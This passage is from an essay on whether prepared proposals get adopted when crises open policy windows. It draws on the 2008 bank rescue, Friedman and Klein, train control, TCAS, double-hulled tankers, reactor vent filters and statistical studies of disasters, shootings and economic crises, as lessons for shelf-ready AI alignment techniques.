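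Work on the auctions continued until October 26, when the team returned from New York believing it could run them. That evening Paulson and his senior staff decided to cancel them. The first auction might have taken place in early December and bought a few hundred million dollars of securities. The staff thought they needed to buy at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months at the probable later pace of $5 billion or $10 billion a month. Paulson (2008) wrote in *Fighting the Financial Crisis, One Challenge at a Time* that $700 billion of purchases would have had a significant effect in mid-September, but that half that amount was not enough in a worse economy.

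### What the prepared plan contributed

The memo clearly saved time on the decision. The Treasury and the Fed had already discussed the options and a rough size for the fund, so Paulson could go to Congress within days of Lehman's failure. It is less clear whether he needed the memo to move that quickly. Swagel writes that people in the markets had been telling the Treasury for months to buy the bad assets, so the idea would probably have been available anyway.

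The memo saved much less time on implementation. Nobody had built the auctions before September, and Congress then made them harder by adding rules on executive pay and requiring banks to give the government rights to buy their shares. An alignment technique that existed only as a published paper would likewise still have to be built.

Buying bank shares was also on the April list, so the money still went to one of the memo's options. But some of the preparation was already out of date. Treasury staff had been designing a programme that would match whatever private investors put into a bank, and by October hardly any private investors were willing to invest. The replacement was ready in four days largely because it was simple, with standard terms that could apply to any bank.

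The law's definition of "troubled assets" mattered at least as much as the memo. It included any financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, thought necessary to buy for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubts about relying on asset purchases alone and thought broad authority was important. Without that authority, the Treasury would have had to return to Congress during the panic.

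Other prepared ideas had mixed results in the same crisis. In 2006 Paulson failed to get Congress to strengthen the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies with implicit government backing. Congress granted the new powers in July 2008, and the regulator used them to take over both companies in September. This is almost exactly the process Friedman described. In October 2007 the Treasury proposed subsidising interest rates for struggling homeowners, and the Obama administration adopted a refined version in March 2009. The Treasury had also published a complete plan for reorganising financial regulation in March 2008, but its staff agreed that September was the wrong time to propose it.

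Paulson still believes in this kind of preparation. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 he called for another emergency plan to be "on the shelf" in case investors stopped buying American government debt.

### Klein's objection

The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein, in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), quotes Friedman's passage and treats it as a strategy for avoiding democracy. She argues that free-market economists could not win majorities for their full programme in normal times, so they waited for coups, wars and disasters and pushed it through while the public was too disoriented to resist.

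Chile is her main case. Before the military coup of September 1973, a group of Chilean economists, many of them trained at the University of Chicago, wrote a long economic programme known as "the Brick". The new government, a dictatorship that had closed the national congress, had the programme almost immediately and made deep spending cuts from 1975. The Brick was ready to use when the government changed, as advocates of preparation recommend, but Chileans had no vote on it.

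Klein also discusses New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Three months after the flood, Friedman wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the destruction of the city's schools was a tragedy and also an opportunity to introduce vouchers. Louisiana instead mostly created charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently managed.

Johan Norberg of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in 2008 that Klein had misrepresented Friedman. Friedman opposed the Iraq war, criticised Chile's political system and thought governments should tell the public about reforms in advance. Norberg also disputed her cases, including her claim that the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square cleared the way for market reforms in China. He says they stalled reform for years. The 1982 preface gives Norberg some support, since the passage on crises directly follows one about people persuading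 themselves by thinking issues over at leisure.

Another reply, which Klein accepts, is that anyone can prepare for a crisis, whatever their politics. In a 2020 video about the pandemic, she quoted the same passage, said Friedman had been right about this, and urged people on the left to have their own ideas ready. She agrees with him that prepared ideas have an advantage in a crisis, but she objects to how governments adopt them.

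These replies do not fully answer the point about consent, and the 2008 rescue shows why it matters even in a democracy. The Treasury's three-page draft would have put Paulson's decisions beyond review by any court, and Congress exercised control by adding audits, a special inspector general and an oversight panel. But Congress had voted for a plan to buy bad assets, and the Treasury bought bank shares instead. Swagel says Congress would never have approved the share purchases if Paulson had asked for them. He insists that the change was not a trick, and the Treasury's weeks of work on auctions for the bad assets support him. But the change fed hostility to the programme, and by early November officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money.

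Advocates of alignment methods can reduce this problem by publishing the methods and inviting criticism well before a crisis. The Break the Glass memo, by contrast, circulated only among officials. Friedman's politics may also distract people, and one reader of *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* advised citing other authors alongside him for this reason.

### Counting the failures

People remember the passage because of floating exchange rates and the end of the draft, and seldom mention the money-growth rule. Friedman's list of fourteen unjustified government activities is a better test, because he published it before anyone knew which of them would end. By his count in the 1982 preface, only conscription had ended, after twenty years that included the Vietnam War, two oil shocks and double-digit inflation, and he warned that it could return. On many of the others, he thought the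 country had moved further from his principles.

One success in fourteen is consistent with the second claim, which is only that governments choose from the ideas available, but it suggests that any particular proposal has poor odds, even when crises are frequent and its author is famous. Friedman could accept such odds because books and lectures are cheap. Researchers who keep a costly alignment technique ready have to pay for the computing and staff to retest it whenever the models change.

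## Case histories of costly safety technologies adopted after accidents

Friedman's proposals and the Treasury's memo were policies, whereas a costly alignment technique is more like a piece of safety equipment. Four technologies from transport and nuclear power are closer comparisons. In each case, engineers had worked on an expensive method for years, but most of the companies that would have to pay for it had not adopted it when an accident happened that it might have prevented or made less harmful. US authorities later required automatic braking for trains, collision warnings for airliners and double hulls for oil tankers, but not filters on the emergency vents of nuclear reactors.

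### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) automatically brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast if the driver does not. A computer on the locomotive receives information about speed limits and the track ahead by radio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked for a study of automatic train control in 1970, after a head-on collision between two commuter trains killed four people in Connecticut. The NTSB was still pressing for the technology in 2008.

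The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) preferred that railroads install positive train control voluntarily. According to its *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), railroads tested two radio-based systems in the 1980s with some success but did not deploy them widely, mainly because of cost. The FRA later put about $40 million into prototypes. Studies in 1994, 1999 and 2004 all concluded that the safety benefits alone could not justify the expense.

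By 2008 the equipment was partly ready. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had run a version on parts of its line between Washington and Boston for several years. The FRA had approved another version for 35 sections of the network of BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads. The four biggest freight companies had all chosen core technology from the same supplier. But nobody had a large system that worked across several freight railroads, whose trains often use one another's track.

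A bill requiring PTC was also partly ready. In 2005 a wrongly set switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, sent a freight train into a parked one, and escaping chlorine killed nine people. The accident helped prompt the bill, which reached the House of Representatives in May 2007. By August 2008 each chamber had passed a version, but they had not agreed on a common text.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A rail safety bill had stalled before the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accord reached on rail bill*, but congressional negotiators agreed on its text 11 days after the crash. The president signed it on October 16. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, which can stop a train automatically. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California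 had wanted the most dangerous lines equipped by 2012, while rail officials said the technology could not yet work dependably in a region with so much mixed traffic.

The officials were right about the engineering. Two years later, *Rail Safety* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that suppliers were still developing the software needed to test and run the components. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reported that a working system had more than 20 major components. Some had existed before the law, but nobody had designed or tested them for this purpose. One small railroad found thousands of defects in testing, and one commuter railroad said some of its costs had tripled because so few suppliers could do the work. Of 29 railroads interviewed, 20 expected to finish between one and five years late.

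In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all the hardware. People died on lines where the system was not yet working, including eight in an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on December 29, 2020, two days before the final deadline, that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles.

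Official estimates never showed the law's benefits exceeding its costs. The regulator estimated costs of $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010). The benefits were small partly because most rail deaths in the United States involve trespassers or vehicles at road crossings, and PTC does not address either.

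Cost estimates also rose as implementation proceeded. In 2004 the FRA had expected the equipment to cost between $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion, excluding installation and the communications network. By 2018 it expected full implementation to cost about $14 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The cost of a method that nobody has deployed at scale is hard to estimate, so advocates of an alignment technique will find it difficult to provide the cost estimate that being shelf-ready requires.

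Ellig and Horney (2016), in *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, searched the congressional hearings and committee reports for any weighing of costs against benefits and found very little. Only one witness mentioned the 2004 study. Their paper comes from the Mercatus Center, which tends to be sceptical of regulation, but the hearings are public, so the finding is easy to check. The ratio of roughly 20 to 1 leaves out possible business gains such as fuel savings. Counting these, the FRA thought PTC might pay for itself in 20 to 25 years, although railroads disputed the gains.

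PTC is therefore an exception to Kingdon's finding that specialists tend to drop expensive ideas. The regulator's economists had repeatedly rejected it, but it survived because the NTSB, which had no duty to compare costs with benefits, kept recommending it.

### Airborne collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a cockpit device that sends a radio query to the transponders other aircraft already carry for air traffic control. It uses the replies to work out whether a collision is likely and, if so, tells the pilot to climb or descend. TCAS needs no equipment on the ground, so an airline could benefit without waiting for every other company to finish installing it, unlike a railroad installing PTC.

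A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 started the search for a cockpit device to prevent midair collisions, and another over San Diego in 1978 led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pursue what became TCAS. The FAA took charge of the research, prototypes and technical standards. Piedmont Airlines flew about 2,000 hours of trials with the device during the 1980s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

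On August 31, 1986, a small private plane hit an Aeromexico airliner over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, and 82 people died, some of them on the ground. Until then the FAA had supported voluntary development of a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Within three weeks its head, Donald Engen, said he would require the system on large aircraft. "We're going to force the issue," he told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Time's *Flying with TCAS II* put the price at about $80,000 a plane, or more than $500 million for the American commercial fleet.

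The technology still needed a good deal of work, though Engen had described it as ready. In December 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to finish developing it and to see that airlines installed it on every plane with more than 30 passenger seats by the end of 1991. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program* (1990) describes both obligations as parts of one law. Shortly after the law passed, GAO reported that the FAA was still evaluating a prototype in scheduled service and expected commercial units by early 1990. Piedmont had already ordered 81. Congress amended the law in December 1989 to give airlines until the end of 1993.

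The law's requirement was based on the number of passenger seats, so it left out cargo planes. Aviation Today (2002) reported that the FAA was only then proposing to cover them. Cargo carriers objected that a newer technology would do the job better. An operator exempt from the original requirement could delay adoption for another decade.

TCAS seems to have worked. The FAA said in a 2024 presentation that the risk of midair collision had fallen by 90 percent, partly because of TCAS, according to The Air Current. After a midair collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require the next version of TCAS.

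### Double-hulled tankers

A double-hulled tanker has two steel skins with an empty space between them. In a moderate collision or grounding, the outer skin breaks and the oil stays inside. It costs very roughly 10 to 20 percent more to build than a single-hulled tanker and needs more maintenance.

Double hulls needed the least invention of the four technologies, since shipyards already built some chemical and gas carriers with them. At an international conference on marine pollution in 1973, the United States proposed double bottoms for large new tankers, which would have protected the underside of the ship but not its sides. Other governments refused. The United States tried again after several tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77, and a 1978 conference settled on the cheaper measure of placing ballast tanks where they would shield part of the cargo. Adopting this weaker measure closed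 the policy window, as Kingdon would have expected.

On March 24, 1989, the single-hulled *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. In April 1990 the oil company Conoco announced that its new tankers would have double hulls, before any law required them. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act that summer, and the president signed it in August, 17 months after the spill.

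The act required double hulls on new tankers almost immediately but phased out existing single-hulled ships by size and age from 1995 until 2015. The phase-out made the change much cheaper, because owners would have scrapped many of the older ships anyway, but it also allowed single-hulled tankers to visit American ports for two decades.

International rules followed in 1992 and allowed an alternative called the mid-deck design, which divides the cargo horizontally so that water pressure keeps the oil in if the bottom tears. The United States did not accept it. The design had attracted serious attention only after the spill, when Congress was already committed to double hulls. Two later spills off Europe, from the *Erika* in 1999 and the *Prestige* in 2002, led governments to bring forward the international retirement dates for single-hulled ships.

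### Filtered vents

Some boiling water reactors, including those at Fukushima, have relatively small containment structures. If the core overheats, pressure can rise until operators have to release radioactive steam and gas to stop the structure from failing. A filtered vent passes the gas through water, sand or metal fibres, which catch most of the radioactive particles. Sweden, France, Germany and Switzerland adopted such filters in the 1980s and 1990s, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

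In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owners of 31 American reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's to ensure that the reactors had reliable vents, but did not require filters. That November its staff recommended adding filters, at an estimated cost of about $15 million per reactor. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could express in dollars did not cover the cost, and based their recommendation on considerations that were harder to price, such as the value of an extra barrier when nobody knows exactly how an accident will unfold.

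The industry proposed a cheaper alternative, pumping water into the damaged containment. It argued that the water would trap much of the radioactive material, and that plants could pump it largely with emergency equipment they were already buying. In March 2013 the commissioners required vents that would still work during a severe accident and asked the staff to study filtering further. In August 2015 they ended that work without requiring filters.

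Japan's new safety rules, by contrast, made filtered vents a condition for restarting boiling water reactors. The accident and the technology were the same in both cases, but the accident had happened in Japan.

### Readiness, cost and organised support

| Technology | State at the accident | Cost | Decision | First deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Running on some lines; no large system shared between freight railroads | About $14 billion | Law after 34 days | 2015 | 2020 |
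| TCAS | Prototypes in airline trials | Over $500 million | FAA announcement within 3 weeks; law after 16 months | 1991 | 1993 |
| Double hulls | In use on other kinds of ship | Roughly 10–20 percent on a new tanker | Law after 17 months | 2015, in stages from 1995 | 2015 |
| Filtered vents | In use in Europe | About $15 million a reactor | Sent for more study after 2 years; dropped after more than 4 | None | Never |

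Readiness alone does not explain which technologies were adopted. American utilities could have bought filtered vents like those European plants had used for years, whereas Congress ordered railroads to install PTC before anyone had finished developing it. Some readiness probably mattered, since Congress would have struggled to order PTC if no train had ever run with it, and there was no TCAS to require after the 1956 collision. But the successful methods needed only a convincing demonstration.

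Cost does not explain the results either. The staff estimated that filters for all 31 reactors would cost about $465 million, which is close to what TCAS cost and a small fraction of what PTC cost.

The decision-maker's obligations probably mattered more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can generally require new equipment on existing reactors only if a substantial gain in safety justifies the expense. The FRA applied much the same reasoning to PTC and for years declined to require it. Congress faced no such test and overruled the FRA. A regulator can also act by itself, as the FAA did with TCAS, but the FAA had developed the device and its own head advocated it.

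Organised support also differed. A respected accident board backed PTC for 38 years. The American government had already argued for double bottoms, a partial version of the double hull, at international conferences in the 1970s. The commission's technical staff and some members of Congress supported the vent filters, but the industry and other members of Congress opposed them and could point to another way of reducing the release. An expensive alignment technique would probably be in a similar position in a crisis, because a company could say that better monitoring would achieve most of the same result for less.

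Four cases cannot separate these explanations, because several of the explanations predict the same outcomes. Nobody with the power to decide championed the filters, a cheap alternative was available, and no American died in the accident that preceded the proposal. Any one of these might have been enough to prevent their adoption. The selection of cases also favours the argument for preparation. People remember PTC and TCAS because governments adopted them, and a fair sample would include the many devices that engineers proposed after accidents but nobody adopted.

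The effect of the accidents is also uncertain. Both chambers had passed a positive train control (PTC) bill before the Chatsworth crash, so Congress might have enacted one a year or two later even without the crash.

### Commitment before completion

None of the three adopted technologies was in full use until years after its accident, and no plausible policy window lasts that long. They succeeded because the law committed an industry to the method before the work was done. The condition that lead time must be no longer than the window, $L \le W$, is therefore too strict for methods that governments require. Lead time has two parts:

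$$L = L_c + L_i$$

Here $L_c$ is the time needed to make a proposal credible enough for decision-makers to commit to it, and $L_i$ is the time from that commitment until the method is in use. Only $L_c$ has to fit inside the window, provided the commitment lasts through $L_i$. $L_i$ was six years for TCAS, counted from the 1987 law, 12 years for PTC, and more than 24 years for double hulls.

Preparation shortened the time between accident and law, which is the part that matters for a policy window. The PTC law came 34 days after Chatsworth, but the bill had been in Congress since May 2007 and took more than 17 months in all. The laws on TCAS and double hulls came 16 and 17 months after their accidents. Those accidents happened at or near the beginning of the usual legislative process, while Chatsworth happened near the end. For an advocate, a bill that has already passed through committees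 may save more time during a crisis than another year of engineering.

Congress also avoided deciding which PTC system was best. It defined PTC by what the system had to prevent and left the design to the railroads. In 1999, an advisory group of railroads, unions and suppliers had agreed that PTC's three core functions were to prevent collisions between trains, enforce speed limits and protect track workers. The law added a fourth, stopping trains from running through a wrongly set switch, which had caused the Graniteville accident. A legislature can only write such a law if somebody has already worked out how to describe and check the result it wants.

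Committing early had drawbacks. Most railroads chose a basic form of PTC, partly to meet the deadline, and so gave up much of the efficiency that a fuller version might have brought. Suppliers could charge more because every company was buying at once. The requirement also came to cover less track. Railroads could avoid installing PTC on certain lines by rerouting toxic cargo, and after a lawsuit the FRA relaxed its rule in 2012, which removed about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles.

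Congress extended the 2015 deadline when most railroads were about to miss it, but kept the requirement. The FRA could fine railroads that did not comply, and the government eventually provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Such requirements do not always last. In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install an earlier kind of automatic stopping device. The devices were expensive to maintain, passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, and the regulators let railroads remove much of the equipment. The Chatsworth collision occurred on track that had no such device.

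## Statistical studies of whether crises change policy

People who study single accidents tend to choose ones that led to well-known laws, as with three of the four technologies above. A statistical study can also include crises that led to no policy change, and compare all the crises with ordinary years. Researchers have done this for natural disasters, mass shootings and economic crises, in every case studying governments. Their results bear on premise 2, that a crisis increases how much decision-makers will sacrifice, and less directly on premise 4, that they choose from what already exists.

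### Natural disasters and disaster policy

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters lead to better disaster policy in 85 countries. It used progress reports that countries made under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan adopted by governments in 2005 to reduce losses from floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Countries scored their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

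The study measured policy change as the change in each country's average score between the 2007–2011 reports and the 2011–2015 reports. It then took the number of disasters each country suffered in 2007–2011, and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses, and divided each figure by the country's own long-term average. A value above 1 meant a worse period than usual. If disasters prompt reform, countries with values above 1 should have improved more than the others.

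The relationship between the severity of hazards and policy change was very weak and slightly negative. This held across different measures of severity and across long-term averages covering 10 to 40 years. Most countries reported some progress, but the average gain in each of the framework's five policy areas was only 0.15 to 0.25 points. Neither a country's income nor the type of hazard made much difference.

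The average includes countries with similar experiences but very different results. Chile and Japan are both rich, and their economic losses were 5.5 and 3.4 times their 30-year averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain. Japan's did not change, even though its losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The largest gain, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

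Japan's score also shows that this design can miss individual measures. Its new requirement for filtered vents is the kind of expensive measure that advocates of a safety technology hope for, yet the score did not change. An average over 22 broad activities is a poor guide to any single measure. Officials also scored their own countries, and an official who has just seen a warning system fail may give it a lower score even if the government is now improving it. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that no money depended on the scores, so countries had little reason to distort them. They also found that countries with high starting scores were no less likely to improve. Their result is good evidence that disasters do not raise the general standard of disaster policy within a few years, but weaker evidence about particular laws.

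In *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt of Uppsala University suggests that whether a disaster changes policy depends on the political aftermath, when people question how decision-makers performed. Leaders may respond by promising reform or by insisting that the existing system is sound.

Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. According to Brookings, he found that a focusing event does not automatically open a policy window. Its effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Earthquakes had a community of seismologists and engineers who wanted better research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so a hurricane was more likely to lead to a debate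 about relief than about prevention. Nuclear power had organised groups on both sides, and each could use an accident to argue its case.

This fits the history of filtered vents, whose opponents were at least as well organised as their supporters. But Birkland compared only four kinds of event in one country, and they differ in many ways besides the strength of their advocates. His comparison also provides more evidence about which subjects Congress discussed than about which measures it adopted.

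### Gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings allow a cleaner test. They are rare and receive heavy news coverage, and nobody can predict when or where they will happen, so a state that has just had one is otherwise much like a state that has not. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) examined 169 shootings between 1989 and 2014 in which at least four people died, excluding gang violence, other crimes such as robbery, and most family killings. They also collected all 20,409 gun bills introduced in the 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

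Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change over the same period in states without one. This cancels out anything that affects every state at once, such as a national election. As a check, they assigned imaginary shootings at random to years without a real one and found no effect.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3 percent. Mass shootings cause roughly one in 800 gun deaths, but each of those deaths had about as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides, though this estimate is imprecise. News coverage seems to be part of the reason. An extra hour of coverage on the national evening news was associated with 13 percent more bills, but the deadliest shootings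 also received the most coverage, so the effects of coverage and deaths are hard to separate.

Luca and colleagues paid eight people, who did not know the purpose of the study, to read summaries of the new laws. Two people classified each law as tightening gun restrictions, loosening them, or something else. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a shooting. Where Democrats controlled it, neither the number of laws that loosened restrictions nor the number that tightened them changed significantly. Overall, shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions.

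The 115 percent increase starts from a low base, since the average state passed a loosening law only once every four years. The two readers who classified the laws disagreed about nearly half of them, and only 37 percent of all the laws entered this part of the analysis. The estimate for tightening laws is therefore too imprecise to rule out a modest rise. The design also cannot detect a national response, because a shooting that changed laws everywhere would look the same as one that changed nothing.

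Texas and Florida, both with Republican legislatures, loosened some gun laws after school shootings in their states. Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry guns, and Florida allowed teachers to carry them. Supporters believed that armed staff would stop an attacker, so they regarded the laws as a direct response to the crisis.

These results support half of Friedman's claim. Legislators who act within a year have little time to invent anything, so they probably relied on proposals that gun-rights groups already had, although the study did not trace where each bill came from. But they passed laws that the people in power already favoured. Both sides had ideas lying around, and a shooting did not make Republican legislators choose the other side's. Supporters of gun rights were also better organised, since groups favouring gun control had less than a tenth of the National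 Rifle Association's membership. Advocates of a costly alignment method should expect a crisis to have the same effect on executives or officials who believe that the best protection against dangerous AI is more capable AI under their own control.

After shootings that killed ten or more people, however, laws tightening restrictions increased significantly under both parties. That result depends on only 11 cases, so it could easily change with a few more. Surveys show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, by Frey and Kirk, uses the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll. Its interviews were sometimes under way when a shooting occurred. Between 1987 and 2018, shootings generally increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but school shootings increased support for gun legislation among both Democrats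 and Republicans. Most crises are therefore not shocking enough to change the minds of people who start out opposed, but some are.

Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects advocates of gun control to do better in future, because they are now well organised and ready to promote specific policies whenever the subject is in the news. If he is right, gun laws should have been tightened more after shootings since 2014 than in the period covered by the earlier data. Their opponents have organised too, and by the time he said this, more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

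### Economic crises and reform

Economists have tested the same idea for longer and call it the crisis hypothesis. One common explanation is a war of attrition. Two groups know that the government has to reduce its deficit, but each wants the other to bear most of the cost, and each can block a plan it dislikes. Neither knows how much the delay is hurting the other, so both hold out. The deficit continues until one side finds waiting too painful and gives in. A crisis makes waiting more painful, so one side gives in sooner.

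*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Drazen and Easterly, 2001) compared countries in extreme trouble with countries in moderate trouble. If crises prompt reform, the extreme cases should later do better than the moderate ones. They did after very high inflation, and also where the black-market price of foreign currency was far above the official one, which usually means the government is holding its exchange rate at an unrealistic level. They did no better after large budget deficits, large deficits in trade and other foreign payments, or a shrinking economy.

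They suggest that foreign aid may help explain the pattern, because donors cut aid when inflation or the black-market price became extreme. An earlier paper by Michael Bruno and William Easterly, *Inflation's Children*, similarly found that among countries that could not pay their foreign debts, those with high inflation reformed more and recovered better than those with low inflation, which had received more aid. Aid may therefore remove the pressure to change. Another possible reason is that economists largely agree on how to stop very high inflation but disagree about how to restart growth. That would fit Kingdon's finding that a problem needs a workable solution before officials act on it.

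Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, found that crises had an effect on budget deficits. They used annual data for rich and developing countries from 1960 to 2003, and counted a country as in crisis when its deficit was in the worst quarter of the sample, above 4.75 percent of GDP. One year later, the deficit had fallen by about 1.5 percentage points of GDP more than after a non-crisis year. In countries with a directly elected president, it fell by a further 1.9 points. After four years, the reductions were 5.3 points in presidential systems and 4 points in others.

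Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway. An unusually bad deficit tends to be followed by a less bad one, as when a recession ends, and a country without a large deficit has little to cut. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the crisis hypothesis hard to test. The difference between types of government is more convincing evidence, because a natural rebound should shrink deficits under all of them. Governments also made larger cuts when one party controlled both the executive and the legislature, and when fewer institutions could block a decision. Cuts were more likely soon after an election. International Monetary Fund programmes, which lend to countries in difficulty in return for reforms, had at most a weak effect.

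A later study, *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021), examined policies instead of economic results and came to a different conclusion. It combined a list of 306 financial crises with seven indicators of how far governments had freed their markets, covering trade, farming, telecommunications, electricity and finance. The data cover 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. Like the gun study, it used a difference-in-differences comparison, and it looked for reform in the year of a crisis and the four years after it.

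In democracies, a crisis had no significant effect on these reforms. In autocracies, governments reversed earlier reforms in several parts of the economy after a crisis. Gokmen and colleagues think rulers who feared being overthrown were trying to please powerful business interests. In democracies, a crisis made both political instability and IMF involvement more likely, and they suggest that the two pressures together lead to a stalemate.

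"Reform" in this study means a move towards freer markets. One of its indicators falls when the state owns more of the banking system, so a government that rescued its banks by taking them over could appear to have reversed reform. The study shows that a financial crisis does not reliably push governments in the direction Friedman wanted, and that policy in autocracies moved the other way. Governments may still have responded to crises in ways that the study does not count as reform.

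Some earlier studies found more market reform after a crisis. Fidrmuc and Mayes cite work by Bruno and Easterly in which governments tended to privatise companies and open up their economies after episodes of high inflation. Gokmen and colleagues cite Pitlik and Wirth, who found more liberalisation after severe inflation and severe slumps in growth. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), a review with the same title as Easterly and Drazen's paper, calls the crisis hypothesis one of the most widely accepted ideas in political economics, but says that researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Much of the disagreement comes from how studies define a crisis, which is inflation of 14 percent in one study and a bank failure in another.

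### What a crisis does to the government itself

These studies mostly treat the government as a fixed feature of the country, but a crisis can change who is in power and how much they can do. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (*Resolving Debt Overhang*, 2014) argue that financial crises make countries more divided just when reform would be most valuable. They compared politics in the five years before and after each crisis in a sample of 70 countries.

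After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of about 56 percent, while the opposition's rose by 8 points. This happened whether or not the government had changed, so voters were not only punishing whoever was in charge. Legislatures also became more fragmented. In surveys of about 250,000 people in 60 countries, fewer people placed themselves in the political centre after three of the four kinds of crisis studied.

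The evidence is weakest for the last step of the argument, that this division then blocks financial reform. Mian and colleagues call their evidence for it "less clear-cut" because their estimates of the effect on reform are close to zero but imprecise. They studied financial crises, which set lenders against borrowers, and a natural disaster or an industrial accident may not divide people in the same way.

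Even so, their findings complicate those of Alesina and colleagues. If strong governments respond best to crises, and financial crises tend to weaken governments, the best chance for reform may come early, before the governing majority shrinks, or after an election that produces a new one. The 2008 bank rescue fits the first possibility, since Congress passed it within weeks of the Lehman bankruptcy. By 2011, the United States was in political deadlock over its debt.

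### How often crises lead to change

None of these studies gives a general rate at which crises produce new policy, because they estimate average effects and define crisis and change differently. The gun study comes closest. Across all legislatures, a shooting was followed by about 9 percent more gun laws. The average state passed about 2.6 such laws a year, so this amounts to roughly one extra law for every four shootings. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be smaller, or even zero. The average effect of disasters on policy is about zero, and the effect of financial crises in democracies is too small to detect. Only very high inflation has led to change fairly consistently.

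Premise 2 therefore holds only under some conditions. The budget studies show governments making real sacrifices, since cutting a deficit means raising taxes or reducing spending. A law allowing teachers to carry guns requires very little sacrifice from a legislature, and progress on the Hyogo activities could mean anything from a new committee to an expensive warning system. The evidence that crises increase willingness to make sacrifices comes mostly from cases in which delay hurt the people who had to give way, unlike a developer that suffers little from an AI incident.

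The conditions that made change more likely were mostly in place before the crisis. The people in power already favoured the measure and had enough control to pass it, and organised supporters were pressing for it. Severity mattered in some studies, where very high inflation and the deadliest shootings had effects that milder events did not, but it made no difference to disaster policy. Advocates cannot control how bad a crisis is, but they can find out beforehand who would have to approve a method, what those people already believe, and who would argue for it when a crisis comes.

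The studies provide less evidence about premise 4, because none of them recorded whether a finished proposal existed before each crisis, so none could compare prepared proposals with improvised ones. Researchers could use the gun data to check which of the laws passed after a shooting had failed as bills in an earlier session, and whether those old bills became law more often than bills written after the shooting. If they did not, the case for preparing early would have to rest on examples such as positive train control, where a bill was already pending in Congress when the trains collided.

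## Evidence on how long policy windows stay open

Premise 3 of the argument for preparation is that a policy window is shorter than the time needed to develop a method. Kingdon is usually cited for this, but he called windows short based on his impression from interviews and never gave a number. DeLeo and colleagues likewise call a window an "often fleeting opportunity". A well-funded team might make a costly alignment technique credible after an incident if windows last two years, but not if they last a few weeks.

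### Why nobody has timed them

No published study appears to have timed a sample of policy windows from opening to closing. Researchers usually recognise a window by the policy that came out of it, so they tend to miss windows that produced nothing. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone can exploit them, which may well be true, but nobody could establish it without counting the unused ones. They also point out that only recurring windows, such as annual budgets, have a length known in advance.

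Choosing a starting date is almost as hard. The rail safety law came 34 days after the Chatsworth collision but 1,379 days after the Graniteville accident, which helped prompt the bill. The window therefore lasted about a month or almost four years, depending on which accident opened it.

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested Kingdon's theory on Canadian federal politics by tracking mentions of issues over time. He examined whether agenda setting is routine or discretionary and how much outside events influence it. His data help to explain when windows open, but they may not show how long windows stay open, because politicians can keep mentioning an issue long after they are no longer willing to act on it.

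### How quickly attention fades

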